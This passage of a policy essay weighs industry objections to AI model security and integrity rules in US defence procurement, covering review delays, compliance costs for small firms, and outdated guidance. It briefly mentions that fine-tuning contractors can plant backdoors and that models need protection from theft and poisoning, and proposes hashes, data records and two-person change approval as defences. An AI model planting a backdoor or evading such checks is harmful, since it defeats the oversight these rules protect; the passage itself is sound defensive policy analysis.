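Developers' most common objection to security rules is that the rules will slow them down. An earlier draft of the June order included a request for 90 days of access, which the final version reduced to about a month, as Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reports. Industry representatives had argued that the longer period would delay product releases, according to EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity* (2026). A 90-day wait would seriously delay a company that releases a new model every few months.

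This is a good argument against long reviews just before release, but a weaker one against integrity rules in general. Developers can record data sources, sign checkpoints and control changes while they build a model, without delaying its launch. Congress has also taken the objection into account by requiring the Pentagon, in Section 1513, to weigh slower AI development against the security benefits. Delays are easier to count than undetected tampering, however, so this comparison could lead the Pentagon to do too little.

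Small firms have a stronger complaint. Mitch and colleagues report that many businesses, particularly start-ups with fewer than 50 employees, find the rules for defence contractors and classified work a significant barrier to government contracts. Some avoid defence work altogether. Much of the cost is fixed, because every firm needs a security plan and someone to maintain it. If compliance cost $2 million a year, it would take 20 per cent of revenue at a firm earning $10 million, but 0.04 per cent at one earning $5 billion.

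Regulators usually scale the rules to the risk and offer small firms free advice, templates and training. Exempting small firms completely would be a mistake, because a small contractor that fine-tunes an open model can create the same kind of backdoor as a large developer. Regulators could divide the duties more fairly by asking every supplier for inexpensive measures, such as hashes, data records and two-person approval of changes, and requiring secure buildings and government attack exercises only for frontier developers.

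Some firms may gain from clear requirements. ARI's *Five AI Policy Wins in the NDAA* argues that defence purchasing rules give suppliers a market incentive to protect their models from theft and poisoning. A supplier that already keeps good records could then win contracts over one that doesn't. ARI lobbied for the provision, and nobody can test its prediction until the Pentagon writes the requirements into contracts.

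Companies also warn that rules encourage box-ticking and soon go out of date. The chemical industry's experience supports them. An official review in 2020 found that the government had not updated its cybersecurity guidance for high-risk plants in more than a decade, and that some plants considered it irrelevant. The law behind the government's security programme for these plants expired in 2023, so the government could no longer enforce the programme's rules. To avoid the same problem with AI, lawmakers could write only lasting duties into law, such as keeping records and allowing inspections, and have a technical body revise the required tests every year.
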